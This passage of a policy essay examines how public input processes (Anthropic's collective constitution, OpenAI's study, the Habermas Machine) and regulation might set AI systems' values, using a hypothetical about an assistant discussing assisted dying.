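In a follow-up study, OpenAI asked people to rate six criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10, which recorded how much they cared as well as which side they took. They could add their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so only one person rated each one. On Polis, by contrast, hundreds of others could see a participant's statement.

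### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind tested its tool on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, and again in an online citizens' assembly that represented the UK population. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, a critical study from 2025, describes how the tool works:

1. Each member of a group privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
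2. One language model drafts several group statements from these opinions, and another predicts how much each member would agree with each draft.
3. The members privately rank the drafts, and the system combines their rankings to select a winner.
4. Each member privately writes a comment on the winning statement.
5. The system uses these comments to produce revised drafts, and the members rank them to select the final statement.

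The designers had to decide what makes one draft better than another. In a 2022 version, they chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. A rule that prioritises the least satisfied member could select a different draft, just as the difference principle and the highest average income favoured different economic plans. The designers reported that the two rules gave similar results in practice. The later version simulates a ranked-choice election in which every vote counts equally.

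They named the tool after Habermas because, in their words, he "proposed that when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions, agreement will emerge". Palomo Hernández thinks this misreads him. Habermas holds that people who argue in earnest must be open to agreement, but not that they will reach it, and in a 2022 article he called consensus "unattainable". A debate can be worthwhile if people come away understanding why they still disagree. The machine can't end a debate that way because it always produces a group statement.

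Palomo Hernández also objects that participants write and rank alone, and never have to answer one another. For Habermas, only the better reasons should change people's minds. But someone may accept the machine's statement because it is well phrased, without hearing her opponents defend their view. A defender of the machine could reply that the revised drafts pass on people's objections, and that writing in private protects shy people from loud ones. This is an advantage, but a participant still can't ask whoever raised an objection what they meant by it.

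He makes a similar complaint about the agenda. A language model generated the questions from examples the designers had written, and the designers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. He thinks a political community should choose for itself what to debate. But he concedes that the machine could work just as well on questions participants had chosen, so his criticism applies more to the experiments than to the tool.

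His claim that the machine treats its final statement as closed to further debate is less convincing. He quotes the designers as saying that "a plurality of views may persist", and nothing in the five steps prevents a group from reopening the question. Google DeepMind had not released the machine to the public, so his evidence comes only from what the designers published. That evidence can show which values they built in, but not how people behave when they use the machine.

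Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, complains that digital platforms for participation create an "engineers' democracy" that offers "improved surveys" instead of tools for deliberation. That description fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects fairly well, since neither gave participants a way to argue with one another.

### Choices made before anyone answered

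The organisers of all three projects made decisions that limited what participants could change.

| Decision | Anthropic's public constitution | OpenAI's 2025 study | Habermas Machine experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | US adults who had recently read about and discussed generative AI | People in 19 countries who read English | People in the UK |
| What they responded to | Statements about a chatbot's behaviour, starting with 21 from the organisers | Prompts and replies that the researchers had prepared | Political questions that a model generated from the designers' examples |
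| What the organisers excluded | Duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or technically infeasible statements | Prompts outside their own selection | Questions likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments |
| How they combined answers | By multiplying approval rates in two opinion groups | By comparing rankings with the Model Spec Ranker's and looking for patterns | By a ranked-choice count |
| How answers affected a model's values | The researchers rewrote statements as principles and trained an experimental model on them | Researchers and models drafted changes to the Model Spec | They did not |
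| Who had the last word | Anthropic, on whether to use the result in Claude | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Participants, but only among the machine's drafts |

Somebody had to make many of these decisions, because people can't vote until they know what they are voting on. When Anthropic ran pilots without example statements, participants were often confused and made off-topic proposals.

The organisers therefore supplied 21 examples, seven of which drew on principles from Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues think the examples are unlikely to have made much difference, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them than other people's statements. This argument is reasonable for votes but weaker for the statements people wrote, since the examples were meant to show them what a suitable statement looks like. The researchers could have tested for such an influence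 by giving different examples to two random halves of the sample and comparing the resulting constitutions.

Moderation also required judgements about values. The Collective Intelligence Project removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything. That limit could disappear as systems gain new abilities, and developers would then have to decide whether the AI should report crimes. It also removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. Anthropic lists this removal among its subjective decisions and accepts that reasonable people could disagree with them. The proposal, though possibly a bad one, concerned who should have access to the technology, which is more a question of values than a technical one.

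The researchers merged similar statements, which hid how often people had raised the same idea. For example, they combined ten statements that passed moderation and asked for objectivity, balance or something similar into four. They did not want an idea to get extra weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. Anthropic admits that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and says it is not sure it made the right choice.

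The largest restriction was on what participants were asked about. They could say how a chatbot should talk to its users, but Huang and colleagues note that they did not seek public input on the developer's organisational or governance decisions. Participants read in the instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". They did influence an experimental model, but Anthropic still decided whether to use anything they had written in Claude.

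## Should public processes decide the values built into AI systems?

Anthropic and OpenAI could keep the final decision in their public input processes because no law required them to act on the results. Whether they should give up that power depends partly on what entitles anyone to choose an AI system's values and on who can correct mistakes in that choice.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

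Researchers call the problem of giving AI systems the right aims "alignment". *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) reports that the philosopher Iason Gabriel divides it into a technical task, encoding values in a machine, and a normative one, choosing which values to encode. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues that we can do the normative task without finding the true moral theory. People disagree too much about which theory is true, so he looks for principles that would be fair to them despite their disagreement.

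Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed this argument in "A Matter of Principle?" (2025). Developers often say that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, but these words give little guidance when people's interests conflict, as when a landlord uses an assistant to choose between tenants. Gabriel and Keeling also think that developers owe a justification to everyone their systems affect, including the tenants. They propose that AI systems follow principles produced by fair processes.

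This is close to proceduralism about the common good and has the same problem with error, because the tenants could not say that a fair process had produced a wrong principle. Gabriel and Keeling can avoid this by including equal concern for the tenants in their definition of a fair process, but then they rely on a substantive standard.

*Public Constitutional AI*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024), starts from a concern about power and proposes that the public draft a constitution for AI through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Every developer would have to use a jurisdiction's constitution in training its most advanced models for use there. Abiri thinks AI systems lack legitimacy because people cannot follow how a model reaches its decisions and because its principles do not come from any political community. A public constitution would help most with the second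 problem, since people could debate the general rules but still not see how a model had arrived at a particular reply. He calls the proposal a thought experiment, partly because it assumes that training a model on a constitution works as developers claim.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that the power is rightful. He points out that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could lack legitimacy. A harmful system could also have it, because most people could accept a rule that harms a few of them. His argument therefore gives a good reason to let the public write the rules, but it does not show that those rules would serve the common good.

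Companies and governments agree that AI should serve the common good, including goods such as security and fairness, but they turn these terms into laws and training methods with little public discussion of what the terms mean. In December 2023, for example, a small number of representatives negotiated crucial parts of the EU's AI Act, and citizens had no chance to contest the results. Republican theorists, who follow Aristotle and Rousseau in valuing self-government, see this as a democratic deficit. They also think citizens have a duty to help bring about the common good, so answering a survey about what they want from a chatbot is too small a role for them.

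### Why more participation might not help

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that nothing about AI creates a demand for legitimation that broad participation would meet, and that such participation would duplicate existing institutions and use up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also argues that the public would overlook some moral problems and create others, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

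His point about duplication is persuasive where a law already exists. A country that bans racial discrimination in housing doesn't need an assembly to decide whether a landlord's AI assistant may discriminate. The point is less persuasive where no law applies, as with most of what a chatbot may say about a moral controversy. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) recommends democratic processes for such cases, including influential default behaviours. As for resources, a carer with two jobs can't spend weekends in an assembly, but organisers can pay her and arrange for someone to take over her work. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) consider eight sceptical arguments to be misconceptions, but accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

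Another doubt is whether these processes rest on the right idea of the public. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* rejects the idea that an AI system could improve democracy by collecting everyone's preferences and finding the option with the most support. Critics of this idea, following the American philosopher John Dewey, think of a public as people who share a problem and organise to deal with it. Its members keep meeting and bargaining, and they accept defeat because they expect to win some other time. Randomly selected people who click on statements and then leave will not keep meeting, so they lack this reason to accept defeat.

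David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes such a public, which formed around an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys to patients in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness. They took a decade to reach a compromise most of them could accept. Because these groups lasted, they could object when a proposal ignored them. The thousand Americans who helped write Anthropic's experimental constitution had no organisation through which to object if the company ignored what they wrote.

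Still, kidney patients are unusually easy to organise, because they share doctors and know what they need. People whom a chatbot misinforms may never find out or meet one another. Random selection can reach people whom no organisation represents. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that the public must be able to contest what companies do in its name. That would require lasting groups with access to evidence, even if randomly selected people had helped to write the rules.

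### Collecting values or judging them

Designers had a similar dispute long before chatbots. In the 1990s, Batya Friedman and her colleagues began to develop value sensitive design, a method for considering human values when building technology. Its practitioners identify the people a system will affect and ask what they value. In a hospital, for example, patients may want their records kept private while nurses want to open them quickly.

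The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that value sensitive design lacks the explicit ethical theory it needs. The fact that people value something doesn't show that it is worth valuing, and designers can't work out from a list of values how to trade privacy against speed. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren later agreed that without such a theory, designers cannot distinguish moral values from preferences. Alan Borning and Michael Muller argued in 2012 that the method already relied on overly strong claims about universal values, and that its practitioners should make their own views clearer and give participants a stronger voice.

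Designers who collect people's values must also choose a rule for combining them, and that choice is a value judgement. In *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026) imagine a city deciding where to put several polluting power plants. In a simple majority vote, most residents would put all of them in somebody else's neighbourhood. If votes were weighted by how badly each person would suffer, the residents of that neighbourhood might be able to prevent this.

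This supports Manders-Huits up to a point. The designers need a reason for the rule they choose, but it need not come from a complete ethical theory. They could say that people who will breathe the smoke deserve more influence, and let others challenge that. Borning and Muller's advice is useful here, because nobody can challenge a judgement that designers present as the residents' own opinion.

### How should an assistant discuss assisted dying?

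Suppose a 58-year-old woman with motor neurone disease asks an AI assistant whether she could get help to die, what it would involve, and whether it would be wrong. Canada and the Netherlands allow assisted dying under certain conditions, while many other countries make it a crime. The developer needs a general rule for such conversations, and that rule will also apply when a 25-year-old man asks the same questions on the night he loses his job.

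The developer could let the public decide by vote. Imagine 1,000 adults choose between two rules. Under the first, the assistant declines to discuss assisted dying and gives a helpline number. Under the second, it explains the law and the main moral arguments.

| | Decline | Discuss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 terminally ill voters | 10 | 40 |
| 950 other voters | 590 | 360 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |
| Total if each terminally ill person's vote counts eight times | 670 | 680 |

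If votes count equally, the assistant declines, and the woman can't use it to learn about an option that may be lawful where she lives. Weighting the votes by what is at stake could reverse the result. But disabled people who fear pressure to end their lives and the 25-year-old man also have a great deal at stake, and the vote cannot settle how much weight each of them should have.

If declining wrongs the woman, the voters are unlikely to notice, because they don't see her conversation. Her doctor might notice, but she may not, since the assistant never tells her what it left out. A second vote could correct the rule, but she would have to persuade a majority, and she may not live long enough to do so. A pure proceduralist would also have to say the rule needed no correction.

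Alternatively, the developer could write a fixed list of rules. Suppose one rule is that the assistant must never help anyone end their life, and staff train the model to treat even a question about the law as a request for help. The woman loses the same information, and this time nobody outside the company had a say. However, the staff can test thousands of conversations, notice that the assistant refuses to explain Canadian law to Canadians, and correct this within days. A careful developer might therefore treat her better than the voters did. But nobody else could force the company to make the correction, and the company could reverse it just as quickly.

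The third possibility is a public choice within stated limits. The limits might require the assistant to

- describe the law accurately
- give no instructions for ending a life
- respond to signs of a suicidal crisis
- never encourage anyone to die or suggest that an ill or disabled person's life is worth less than others'.

The public would then decide whether the assistant should mention palliative care without being asked, how fully it should present the moral arguments, and whether it should ever give an opinion. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post, describes assemblies as exceptionally well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but not to diagnosing urgent technical faults. Someone else would therefore have to check the assistant's replies.

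| | Public vote | Developer's fixed list | Public choice within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could be wronged? | Anyone whose needs the majority overlooks: the woman if the assistant declines, or the man if it discusses the subject without safeguards | The same people, and everyone who had no say in the list | People whom a badly drawn limit harms, and those who lose on the questions left open |
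| Who could detect an error? | Doctors, patients' groups and some users, if they see enough replies | Mainly the company's staff, who can test the model on a large scale | Independent testers and affected groups, who can compare replies with the published limits |
| Who could correct it? | A later majority | Only the company | The public for the open questions, and whoever has authority over the limits |

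The third arrangement has two advantages: a fair vote can't deprive the woman of accurate information, and outsiders can test the assistant against a published limit. A believer who wants the assistant to say that assisted dying is wrong may still lose the vote, but he wouldn't lose information he needs for a decision about his own life, as the woman would if a vote could withhold it.

Limits also need interpretation. Suppose the woman writes that she doesn't want to be a burden on her daughter, and the assistant replies that many people in her position feel the same. The reply could be sympathy or encouragement. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) draws on legal theories in which a democratic authority makes general rules and later cases give them specific content, and suggests using AI to create such cases. A panel could publish its decision about the woman's conversation, and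 testers could check whether later replies were consistent with it. Members of the public could also consider such cases before they vote, which participants in Anthropic's project had no chance to do.

The third arrangement therefore works best if the limits are sound and someone trustworthy can revise them, though such a person is harder to find for a chatbot than for a town.

### A global product has no settled citizenry

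A town has a defined electorate, but an AI assistant may have users in almost every country. Political theorists have proposed two main principles for who should take part in a democratic decision. One includes everyone whose interests the decision affects. For the rule on assisted dying, that would mean users around the world and their families and doctors, and nobody could bring them all together as equals. The other includes only people whom the decision coerces. That might be nobody, since using a chatbot is usually voluntary, although a patient whose clinic answers all questions through an assistant has little choice.

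Abiri's proposal avoids this problem by giving each jurisdiction its own constitution. Dutch citizens could then write the rules for assistants in the Netherlands, and Irish citizens the rules for those in Ireland. This arrangement is sensible for democracies, but an authoritarian government could write a constitution itself and call it the public's. A developer might also leave a small country rather than train a separate model for it.

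Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a global process with three layers:

1. Within months, AI companies would use their models to consult people around the world and draft a short statement of what most of them want AI to do and never do.
2. In a slower online deliberation, participants would talk to one another, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct the draft.
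3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global assembly. The United Nations would convene it, and it could ratify, change or replace the earlier text.

Landemore would begin with the companies because only they can reach so many people quickly. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since many people don't use these products and the draft would depend on models that misrepresent some people. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed.

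She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them without throwing them away. This is a fair reason to accept an imperfect beginning. But women who demanded the vote could pressure a government that claimed authority over them, while a farmer who has never used a chatbot has no comparable way to pressure OpenAI. Much therefore depends on whether the slower layers ever happen. Organisers could at least publish results for each region, as Landemore recommends, to avoid inventing a global consensus on questions like assisted dying.

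Human rights law could set limits on the values built into AI systems without anyone having to define a world electorate. More than 170 states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and its Article 19 protects the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". In *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights found that an Irish court order violated freedom of expression by stopping two organisations from telling pregnant women about abortion clinics abroad. The same reasoning supports letting an AI assistant explain Dutch law on assisted dying to a woman whose own country forbids it.

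Human rights law can support the limit on accurate information without settling how an assistant should present the moral arguments. It thus works like the negative standards in Blum's qualified proceduralism. In *Haas v. Switzerland* (2011), the same court accepted that deciding how and when to die is part of a person's private life, but gave states wide discretion because European countries disagreed about assisted suicide. Article 19 also permits some restrictions, for instance to protect public health, so governments and courts would still argue about where the limit lies. And the covenant binds states, so an individual cannot use it directly against a developer.

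### A company that sets the limits has no democratic mandate

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a few outside experts. If that team decides what counts as encouraging someone to die, it makes a moral decision that affects people who never chose the team to make it.

Companies sometimes respond to this kind of complaint by imitating public institutions. Meta set up an Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms and gives reasons as a court would. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary. But they can justify only how the company uses its power, not why it should have that power.

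A developer could reasonably argue that it needs no mandate for a small product with many competitors, just as nobody elects newspaper editors and readers who dislike one paper can buy another. The argument is weaker when a few companies supply most assistants, or when a clinic has chosen the assistant for its patients. A developer does have to set some rule, since even a model that refuses to discuss assisted dying follows one. That justifies setting provisional limits and giving public reasons for them, but it doesn't justify keeping the final say once a public body is ready to decide.

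Such a body would need the power to bind developers. Abiri proposes three principles for regulation, which we can apply to the woman's case. *Integration* means an institution people already recognise, such as a parliament, adopts the limits. *Familiarity* means the institution explains the limits in terms the public knows, perhaps by citing the country's law on end-of-life care. *Contestation* means the woman can appeal to an impartial reviewer, who can correct both the reply she received and the rule behind it.

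Himmelreich could accept much of this, since he wants to make government administration more democratic. A regulator could consult a citizens' assembly before setting the limits, and explain publicly if it departed from the assembly's advice. Some governments already hold such consultations. Gardels's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* describes Engaged California, a state-run platform on which residents deliberate about AI's effects on work and society. But a consultation alone doesn't oblige any developer to change its model.

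Legislation can also leave the choice of values largely to experts and companies. *From technology to democracy* warns that the EU's AI Act relies heavily on technical standards and voluntary codes, which shape the values of AI systems and may favour them over the public. To avoid this, a parliament could decide the controversial questions itself and leave experts to work out how to test for compliance.

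Public bodies can also abuse their power. An elected government might order assistants to say nothing about assisted dying or its own failures. Human rights limits must therefore bind governments as well as developers, and courts must be able to enforce them. Waldron would object that judges disagree about rights too. This objection has more force against a court that dictates exactly what an assistant should say than against one that only stops a government from hiding what the law is, because citizens need that information to argue about changing the law.

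For the woman with motor neurone disease, time is the main difficulty. Landemore's assemblies would take years, and so might a lawsuit. A reviewer who could order the developer to correct a false or missing answer within days would help her more, if she or her doctor noticed the mistake. Neither Anthropic's public constitution nor OpenAI's study gave users such a reviewer.
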